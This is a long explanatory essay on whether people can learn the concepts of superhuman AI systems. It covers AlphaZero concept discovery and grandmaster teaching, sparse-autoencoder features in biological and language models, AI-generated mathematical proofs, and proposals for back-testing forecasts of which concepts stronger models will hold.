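A probe needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a concept that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, got around this by using AlphaZero's own preferences:

1. They found positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 60% against the other. Whatever explained the disagreement was probably something AlphaZero had learned late.
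2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several worse lines.
3. They recorded the network's activations at every step. If z⁺ is the list of activations at one step of the preferred line and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse line, they looked for a list of weights v that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ throughout. They chose weights whose absolute values had the smallest total, which makes most of them zero. (A list containing only zeros also satisfies the inequality, so one has to exclude it.)
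4. They kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero.
5. They kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games.

Suppose a network had three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 0) along the preferred line, and (2, 1, 1) and then (4, 2, 1) along a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) work, because the second activation is higher on the preferred line at both steps. The weights (1, 0, 0) fail at the second step, because 3 is less than 4. AlphaZero might therefore have chosen the preferred line because of whatever the second activation measures. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

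The real layers had up to 16,384 activations, so many lists of weights could have satisfied the inequality by chance. Using several worse lines reduced this problem, and the two filters reduced it further.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A short course of this training could have the same effect as 10,000 or more steps of self-play.

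The novelty test compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters' positions, though the raw positions were about equally varied. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from grandmasters' games.

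This is a reasonable test, but it measures what appears in human games rather than what people understand. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### What the teachability filter excludes

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both. Many of the rejected candidates were probably patterns that applied to only one position or that even weak versions of AlphaZero had learned.

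The filter is also designed to exclude any concept that a weaker network can't learn from a small set of examples. People would probably find these concepts the hardest to learn too, and they are the main concern for anyone who plans to interpret a superhuman system. The method also misses concepts that the network doesn't represent linearly. The study can therefore show that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but not what fraction.

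### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
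|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If ten of the 13 scores changed by at least one whole puzzle and the average gain was 0.85, the standard error should be at least 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the gain would probably be more than luck.

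What the players learned is less clear. They may have learned only to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The network students had a control group that studied random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had none. With a few more players, the study could have given half of them solutions for unrelated concepts. If both halves had improved equally, that would have shown that the particular concepts didn't matter.

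*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's style because he had studied its play for the 2022 paper.

One of the concepts shows how hard such ideas are to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. Because the pawn had moved, White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn that was sheltering its own king.

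Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, but warn that this description may be incomplete. The player who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, without seeing a label or a description. People can apparently learn part of a concept that nobody has stated in human terms.

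The 2023 version also describes a failure with one concept, which involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. AlphaZero often gives less weight to material and king safety than people do, so someone may understand each part of a concept and still weigh the parts wrongly.

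No theory predicted these concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest after the fact that AlphaZero's concepts differ from people's because its goals and limits differ. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will play perfectly, and it gains nothing by winning quickly. People get tired, so they often simplify a winning position, and they may set problems that a human opponent will struggle to solve. This fits the view that a theory must take the learner's goals and limits as inputs, but such a theory would still have to predict something as specific as the bishop manoeuvre.

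It would also have to predict how far each concept extends. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a network rated 2750 in ordinary chess, about the level of a top grandmaster, played Chess960 closer to the level of an amateur. That network wasn't AlphaZero, and it played without search. But Schut and colleagues tested the concepts they found in AlphaZero only in ordinary chess, so some of them may depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces.

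### Putting a program's ideas into words

Language models can describe a chess engine's reasons in words, but often poorly. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored explanations by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. The best models often just listed visible features of the board.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a model look for properties that appear after the engine's move but not after a human's. It nearly tripled the average score without extra training, and it also found useful ideas in Go, draughts and shogi. Like the AlphaZero study, it compares a better line with a worse one. Because the model has to describe the difference in existing words, the method should work best for ideas that people could nearly have described already. A high score shows that an idea generalises, but not that a player has learned it.

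Go offers evidence about a whole community of players. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, which went against centuries of accepted wisdom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits the move with opening up new strategies for human players. Studies listed in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) link AI to better and more novel decisions by Go players, but also to less diversity in their play. Some of the improvement and some of the lost diversity could come from players copying the openings an AI plays most often, so better moves don't prove that players have learned the concepts behind them.

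### Features in biological models

Protein and genome models learn from natural sequences, although people choose what to sequence. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. It found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biology, covering as many as 143 concepts such as binding sites. Brixi and colleagues (2025) found features in the genome model Evo 2 for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Neither model had learned from labels for these concepts.

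Simon and Zou used some features to fill in labels missing from protein databases. These discoveries are easy to state in human terms because each applies a known concept to a protein that nobody had labelled that way. Other features responded consistently to something but matched no existing label. Simon and Zou had a language model describe these in ordinary words. Each description is a hypothesis, and biologists would still have to show that it identifies something real and useful, for example by changing the part of the protein it describes and measuring the effect.

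The matches with known biology support the natural abstraction hypothesis much as AlphaZero's piece values do. In both cases, researchers identified the features after training and compared them with what people already knew. No theory of abstraction had predicted which features the models would contain.

### New ideas in mathematics

A player can learn a game's concepts from thousands of earlier games. But *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) points out that a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet. Its example is colouring. Suppose you remove two opposite corners from an 8×8 grid and try to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. You could try placements for a very long time without finding out why they all fail. The reason is obvious if you colour the squares like a chessboard, because each domino covers one black and one white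 square, and the two missing corners have the same colour.

AI systems now produce proofs with new ideas of this sort. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. These rules may conflict. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. Researchers believe no efficient method can solve NP-hard problems.

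Proofs in this area often encode a colour as a long string of bits that someone can check by reading only a few of them. The "long code", for example, has one bit for the answer to each possible yes-or-no question about the colour. There are eight such questions with three colours and 1,024 with ten.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the AI's paper on the day it appeared. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said the proof invents a completely new and bizarre code through a strange recursive construction. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, but thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

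She also suspected that there might be another proof using a code she considers natural. If someone finds one, the alien construction will be one of several that work, like AlphaZero's choice of reply in the Ruy Lopez. If every proof needs something like the new code, that would be a reason to think the code is a natural concept that people had missed.

### Can mathematicians absorb the ideas?

A written proof is easier to study than a direction in AlphaZero's network. Its definitions state the new concept completely, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. But people can know that a proof is correct without understanding why it works. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson thinks an AI proof of a conjecture he co-wrote is correct, although he doesn't fully understand it.

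People have learned from these systems at different speeds. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant field, and that mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. They built on the model's work, which is some of the best evidence that people can learn from such a system. It probably helped that the ideas, though new to this problem, were already known in mathematics.

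The October results are harder to understand. The day after their release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) predicts that working out what the breakthroughs are will take years. Only ten of the proofs came with even a compressed summary of the model's attempts (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Mathematicians often most want to learn how someone might have thought of a proof's central idea, and a finished proof can leave that out.

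Length is another obstacle, but a first version can be much longer than necessary. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, had 17 million lines of Lean code when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released it in November 2026. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that it soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that Fields medallists (winners of a top mathematics prize) were starting to understand it. Shorter code can be just as hard to read, but this early progress suggests that people could eventually understand the proof.

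Some mathematicians doubt that AI proofs will automatically bring understanding. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł objects that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the Riemann proof doesn't answer this. Hindustan Times describes an open letter in which 28 Fields medallists warned AI companies against closing off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. The worry is plausible because people often develop new concepts while struggling with a problem, and a ready-made answer removes much of their reason to work on it.

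Institutions are starting to treat understanding a result as a separate task from producing it. *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* (UA.News) says that a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will check and explain OpenAI's reported disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi helped to propose in 1999. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A good video would be evidence that at least one person had learned the ideas, although the author could have memorised the explanation.

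Mathematicians had mixed success even at predicting which statements were true. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that some had expected the conjecture to be refuted, until four papers made it look much more likely to be true. Researchers widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI now says its model has disproved. Nobody seems to have predicted the new code from a theory of concepts, and it isn't clear how the theory of natural latents would apply to a construction invented for a proof.

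A construction in a published proof may also differ from the concepts the AI used to find it, so mathematicians could understand the construction thoroughly and still know little about how the AI thinks.

### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts with puzzles, which avoided having to describe them. They note that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, so a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Kim and colleagues tried adding such words to a language model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

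The researchers gave each new word its own list of numbers, like those the model has for ordinary words, and trained only that list on examples of a concept. A user could then use the word to ask for that kind of answer. The method worked for concepts such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. It worked better than putting a few examples in the prompt when answers had to show two or three concepts at once.

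The model could also describe its new words. Hewitt, Kim and colleagues asked it a set of questions, such as what kind of answers a word refers to, and had a second model, Gemini, summarise the replies. The first model described the word trained on wrong answers as meaning giving incorrect answers. To check a description, the researchers put it in a prompt in place of the new word and tested whether it had the same effect.

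Sometimes the model gave an ordinary word that produced the right behaviour even though it seemed unrelated to the concept to people. A description can therefore pass this test and still mislead a human reader. Tools that translate activations into text carry the same risk.

In these experiments, people already knew what the new words were supposed to mean. That made it possible to check the model's descriptions, but it means the results don't show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept this way. The method also can't predict which concepts a model will have, because someone has to supply the examples.

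The AlphaZero method could supply examples of a concept that nobody can name. Researchers could attach a new word to the positions that share one of AlphaZero's concepts, train a chess-playing language model to use the word, and ask the model to explain it. They could then give the explanation to one group of strong players, the example positions to a second group, and random AlphaZero positions to a third. If the first group did best on new puzzles, the explanation would have taught them something the examples did not.

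## Predicting stronger systems from weaker ones

A forecast about superhuman systems has to be based on systems that aren't superhuman, or that are superhuman only in a narrow domain such as chess. A theory can make such a forecast if it includes capability as a variable. Researchers would fit the rest of the theory to weaker systems, increase the capability variable and work out which concepts the theory then predicts.

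The theory of colour words can already predict a stronger system's concepts from weaker ones. In the example with two reds and two blues, a speaker should use only the words "red" and "blue" until the value of accuracy, β, passes about 5.3. Someone who had met only speakers with a lower β could use the theory to predict that a speaker with a β of 6 would split "red" in two. Most theories of natural abstraction have no parameter like β. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, for example, applies equally to a weak mind and a strong one, and it holds in only one direction.

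### Three outcomes for a concept

A useful forecast would place each of a stronger system's concepts in one of three groups:

- **Kept from human use.** The system has a concept that people already have, such as "tree".
- **New but learnable.** People lack the concept but could acquire it, as ancient cultures without a zero could have done.
- **New and beyond human working capacity.** The concept has too many parts that interact at once for anyone to hold in mind, however good the teaching.

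If a system drops a human concept, its replacement belongs to the second or third group. These two groups are hard to tell apart in practice. Trying to teach people the concept shows which group it belongs to only if they learn it, since they may fail because the lesson was bad.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* suggests that concepts of things people can see, such as dogs and tables, should mostly survive, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people already use. It expects theoretical concepts to become alien, since physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' basic concepts of matter. It expects the same of specialised concepts, because an AI may take up activities that people have never tried and form concepts that depend on them, just as nobody would think of a pawn without first inventing chess.

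This seems right about where new concepts will appear, but "alien" can mean either that people don't have a concept yet or that they can't learn it. What people have done so far determines whether a concept is new to them, but they may still be able to learn it, depending on its structure. A child can learn what a pawn is in a minute, and students learn quantum mechanics every year.

### Olah's curve

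The best-known guess about how concepts change with capability comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described a curve Olah liked to use, which plots how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is.

The curve starts high, because the coefficients of a simple linear regression are easy to read. It then dips, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. It rises again towards human level, where models have crisp concepts like ours. Beyond human level it falls, because the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Olah's evidence for the rise was that better image networks seemed to have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

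Olah called the summary pretty accurate. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would sit on the curve, he said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of very useful abstractions that take "more and more effort to understand". So the curve would start to fall while people can still learn the concepts, and concepts that nobody can learn may lie much further along it.

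Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, independently reached a similar view. In *Why AI risk might be solved*, he guesses that systems ten times more intelligent than people will probably still use concepts that people can understand. He would rely on those systems to oversee much stronger ones. Hubinger suspected that the final fall in interpretability appears only because the curve assumes an unaided human observer. With AI help, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

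By 2021, the curve had also been proposed as a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the curve has a peak, then over some range models become stronger as their concepts become more human, which supports a modest form of the hypothesis. On a very strong form, no concepts would work better than ours for some subjects, so the curve for those subjects would never fall from its peak. On this reading, some apparent failures of the hypothesis belong in the dip. For instance, image classifiers that rely more on texture than shape may be too weak or too narrowly trained to have the right concepts yet.

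Researchers can attribute almost any awkward result to the dip unless they say beforehand where it ends. One check would be to compare weak networks with young children. If networks have odd concepts only because they lack data and memory, their mistakes should resemble those of young children, who lack the same things. If the mistakes differ in kind, there is more than one way to be confused, and perhaps more than one set of concepts at human level too.

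In a review of Hubinger's post, Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, doubted the evidence for the rise. He pointed out that the images that most excite a network's neurons can be unrecognisable, which suggests that people don't really know what those neurons represent. He also noted that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people understand human concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from a brain's wiring.

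The curve therefore depends on the tools as well as the models. Cammarata's work on the poles of neurons used a new way of looking at neurons, which greatly increased the share that appeared readable. A single curve also doesn't show the mix of concepts inside one system. If a third of a system's concepts were cruder than ours, a third were like ours and a third were beyond us, the system could be near the peak on average and still be very hard to oversee.

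### More memory, larger concepts

The main reason to expect predictions from weaker systems to fail somewhere above human level is that stronger systems could hold concepts too large to fit in a human brain. Wentworth made an exception for such concepts for this reason.

Whether a person can learn a concept depends more on how its parts interact than on how many there are. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions determine whether a machine breaks down. If the conditions fall into five groups of four, and only one yes-or-no fact about each group matters, the whole rule fits in five tables of 16 lines and one of 32, or 112 lines in all. An engineer could learn it one group at a time. If the conditions don't group this way, the rule may need a line for every combination, which is 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 lines. A computer could easily store that many, but no person could keep them in mind.

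Even with enough memory, the system would still need to learn the rule. A rule with no structure would take about a million examples to learn, one for each line. The most likely concepts beyond human capacity are therefore ones that a network can learn in small steps but that can't be broken into pieces small enough for a person.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* asks why nearly every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to flow charts, consists of a few parts joined by lines. This might be a general fact about good high-level descriptions, but a commenter suggested that it is a fact about people, who can't follow many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at exactly −98°C, for instance. If the commenter is right, the neat structure of human science partly reflects what people leave out.

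Another commenter replied that explaining methanol's freezing point gets easier if one asks for less precision. Chemists might well be able to explain why it freezes at −98°C and not −108°C by comparing methanol with other molecules. So what humans can explain depends on how exact the explanation has to be. People can also understand the program that simulates methanol, even though they can't follow what happens among the simulated molecules. They may therefore be able to compute and use a concept even if nobody can hold it in mind.

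Some recent results fit the idea that larger models can use more complicated patterns. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) tested language models on "impossible" languages, made by altering ordinary text to follow rules that no human language has. Larger models learned these languages better, losing less accuracy relative to normal text than smaller models did. But they did so partly by relying less on grammatical structure and more on meaning, so they may have coped with the alien grammar by using familiar concepts.

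*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ten language models using a tool that learns how long each feature's activity tends to last. The median persistence value rose from 0.125 in the smallest Pythia model (160 million parameters) to 0.338 in the largest (12 billion). Across all ten models, the rank correlation between size and persistence was 0.927, possibly because larger models have more capacity to track things over long stretches of text. Such tracking doesn't imply concepts that people can't grasp, since readers of novels track things for hundreds of pages.

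### Concepts that physics fixes

Extra capacity doesn't help with everything. *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that every observer of a gas in a box ends up with the same few numbers. Even a mind with a billion times our memory would have no use for a more complicated concept of the gas.

This reply also applies to part of the methanol example. Any system that works with methanol will need a rough estimate of the temperature at which it freezes, so it should still have the concept "freezing point" even if we can't understand the full explanation. A forecast should therefore treat the concept and the explanation separately.

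The argument doesn't extend to everything physical, though. A gas loses the details of its past within moments, but a genome preserves details for millions of years, and legal systems preserve them for centuries. A mind with more memory can use more of these preserved details. This suggests a rough rule that stronger systems will keep human concepts for things that quickly lose their details and form new concepts for things that retain them. Unfortunately, people, institutions and human values mostly retain their details, so the rule predicts new concepts for them.

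### How a back-test would work

Researchers don't have to wait for a superhuman system to find out whether a theory can forecast. In a back-test, they act as if today's stronger models did not exist yet:

1. They choose a family of models that differ mainly in size or length of training. The Pythia models are a good candidate because they come in many sizes, with saved copies, called checkpoints, from different stages of training.
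2. Using only the weaker models, they settle the theory, the tool for finding concepts and the rule for deciding when two concepts match.
3. They publish a probability that each concept in the weaker models will persist, split or disappear in the stronger ones. They also describe the new concepts they expect, with a test for each that somebody else could run.
4. Only then do they examine the stronger models and score the forecast against simple baselines.

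Predictions of new concepts are the hardest to score, because there is no fixed list to choose from. One solution would be to mix the theory's candidates with decoys written by people who don't know the theory, then have a third group test the stronger system for all of them. The theory would deserve credit only if its candidates turned up more often than the decoys.

A back-test can also model the limits of human capacity by using the weaker model as a stand-in for people. A concept in the stronger model counts as learnable if the weaker model can learn it from examples, as the student versions of AlphaZero did, and as beyond capacity if the weaker model can't learn it even after generous training. This would show whether the theory can predict a learner's limits. It wouldn't show which concepts people can learn, because networks don't learn as people do.

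Funders and researchers have wanted related evidence for a while. The project proposal *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions* called for evidence on whether the hypothesis holds in practice and how this changes with model size. A back-test would go further because researchers would have to make a prediction, not just report a trend.

### An invented example with 100 concepts

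Suppose researchers find 100 concepts in a weaker model, and 70 of them later turn out to persist in a stronger one. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) The Brier score measures the error of a set of probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability that concept i will persist, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for n concepts is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving everything a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

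| Forecast | Probability of persisting | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% for all 100 | 70 persisted | 0.210 |
| How common the concept is | 85% for the 60 commonest, 47.5% for the rest | 51 of 60 and 19 of 40 persisted | 0.176 |
| Theory | 90% for 60 it favours, 40% for the rest | 54 of 60 and 16 of 40 persisted | 0.150 |
| The same theory with no doubts | 100% for the same 60, 0% for the rest | 54 of 60 and 16 of 40 persisted | 0.220 |

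The theory's squared errors are 54 × 0.1², 6 × 0.9², 16 × 0.6² and 24 × 0.4², which add up to 15. The average over the 100 concepts is 0.150, which is 0.06, or 29%, less than the base rate's error. If the concepts were independent, the standard error of this improvement would be about 0.02, so the improvement would be unlikely to be luck. But real concepts aren't independent. If "spaniel" splits, "poodle" probably does too, so 100 concepts may amount to far fewer separate tests.

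Counting how often each concept comes up achieves more than half of the theory's improvement over the base rate. A theory that beat only the base rate might therefore reflect nothing more than the fact that common concepts last. The forecast in the bottom row divides the concepts exactly as the theory does, but it does worse than the base rate because it is overconfident, treating every prediction as certain.

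The base rate also has to be estimated, because nobody would know in advance that 70% of the concepts would persist. If 60% had persisted between two even weaker models, 60% would be the reasonable guess, and it would score 0.220.

### Forecasts that researchers have tried

The closest real example of a theory that makes this kind of prediction comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a language model builds each representation by adding up a few directions from a very large fixed set, which they call atoms. A sparse autoencoder with room for only m features then has to choose. They prove that it will approximately recover atom i if

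pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the total of these frequencies for all atoms beyond the m commonest, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger autoencoders should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

They don't invent different features, because odd combinations are inefficient. If you saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coined one word for the pair, you would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, so you might as well have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

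Peng and colleagues found that many features persist as autoencoders grow, contrary to the common view that features are unstable and keep splitting. They used autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features found at a size of 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method. More common features were also more likely to persist, which is why a back-test needs the second row of the table.

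The theory also predicted that some lost features would return. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less reliable as the autoencoders grew and narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over, but it recovered at the largest sizes. However, the dip disappeared when the researchers let the small autoencoders use as many features per text as the large ones, so the splitting apparently came mostly from the autoencoders' settings.

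This is a good example of how to test a theory of concepts, but Peng and colleagues varied the size of the measuring tool, not the size of the model. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found that a larger autoencoder contains some features with new information and others that only repackage what a smaller one had already found in the same model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) interprets its results on four language models as a sign that larger models contain more separable factors, but its tool also used more features at a time on larger models. To find out what a stronger model adds, researchers would have to keep the tool fixed, or at least show that the result doesn't depend on the tool.

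In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through the training of two Pythia models. They used a simple statistical rule to predict, from the first 1% of training, which features would last. Given one feature that lasted and one that didn't, the rule picked the one that lasted about 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger.

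That result is weaker than it sounds, because lasting features are rare. When Stecher and colleagues took the rule's top 37 picks in the smaller model, only four (11%) were right. Picking at random would have got about 1.2% right, so the rule is a real improvement but a poor basis for planning. They also fitted and tested the rule on different features of the same models. A stricter test would fit it on the smaller model and apply it unchanged to the larger one.

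Features that last aren't necessarily worth knowing about. Removing all 51 lasting features from the smaller model raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats (about 1.3 bits) per token. Nearly all of the increase came from removing 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the 32 with clearer meanings made almost no measurable difference. A theory could score well in a back-test by predicting that features like those for broken characters will last.

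Other work transfers known features from small models to large ones. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that linear maps with an added shift could transfer autoencoders between models of different sizes. Training an autoencoder on a small model and then transferring it took less compute than training one from scratch on the large model. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should release small versions of their largest models, expects, but does not show, that a method that steers a concept in a model with 1 billion parameters will work on the same concept at 70 or even 700 billion. Even if this holds, it covers only concepts that the small model already has.

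Developers forecast abilities far more often than concepts. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), they routinely use small models to choose the mixture of training data for a large one. The results aren't always reliable, and on some tests models do no better than chance until they have had a lot of training. Still, developers forecasting an ability can start with an existing test. If anyone has published and scored a forecast of which new concepts a larger model would have, the work is not well known.

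### Why a good score might not carry over

A theory could pass many back-tests and still fail on a superhuman system, partly because existing models share training data. This shared data also makes the rising similarity between larger models hard to interpret. A theory that only tracked what is common in human text would do well until a system started to learn mainly from its own experiments.

AlphaZero's checkpoints would make a better test, because they range from random play to play far beyond that of the best humans. Researchers could finalize a theory using only the checkpoints below grandmaster level, then use it to predict the concepts of the later ones. This would be the only back-test described here that crosses the human level without human data. Failure in a domain as simple as chess would be strong evidence against the theory, though success wouldn't prove much about general systems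 because chess is so narrow.

Changes in training methods are a second problem. The recent decline in vision networks' likeness to primate brains seems to come from something other than scale, so a theory based only on size would not have predicted it. A system trained to pursue goals may also need different concepts from one trained to predict text. Researchers could partly check for this by finalizing a theory using models that only predict text, then scoring it on versions of the same models after training on long tasks. They can't run this kind of test for training methods that haven't been invented yet.

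The tools also can't detect some concepts. Most of these methods look for directions in a network's activations. If a stronger model stored a concept in some other form, the back-test would record that the concept had disappeared, or would never list it. Researchers could measure what their tools miss by training networks on artificial data with hidden rules of increasing complexity, then checking which rules the tools can find. If a tool missed every rule with more than ten interacting parts, its failure to find such concepts in a superhuman system would not be evidence that they were absent. People would also find those concepts hardest to learn, so the tools may be least reliable for the concepts that are most important to forecast.

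The size of the gap between the weaker and stronger systems also matters. If a theory is fixed on one model and successfully predicts the concepts of another trained with ten times the computation, that shows it works across a tenfold gap. Researchers could repeat the test with gaps of a hundred and a thousand times to measure how quickly the theory's advantage over the baselines shrinks. If the advantage disappeared by a thousand, nobody should trust the theory's forecasts across larger gaps. If it held steady, the case for extrapolating would be stronger, though the theory could still have a limit that appears only above human level.
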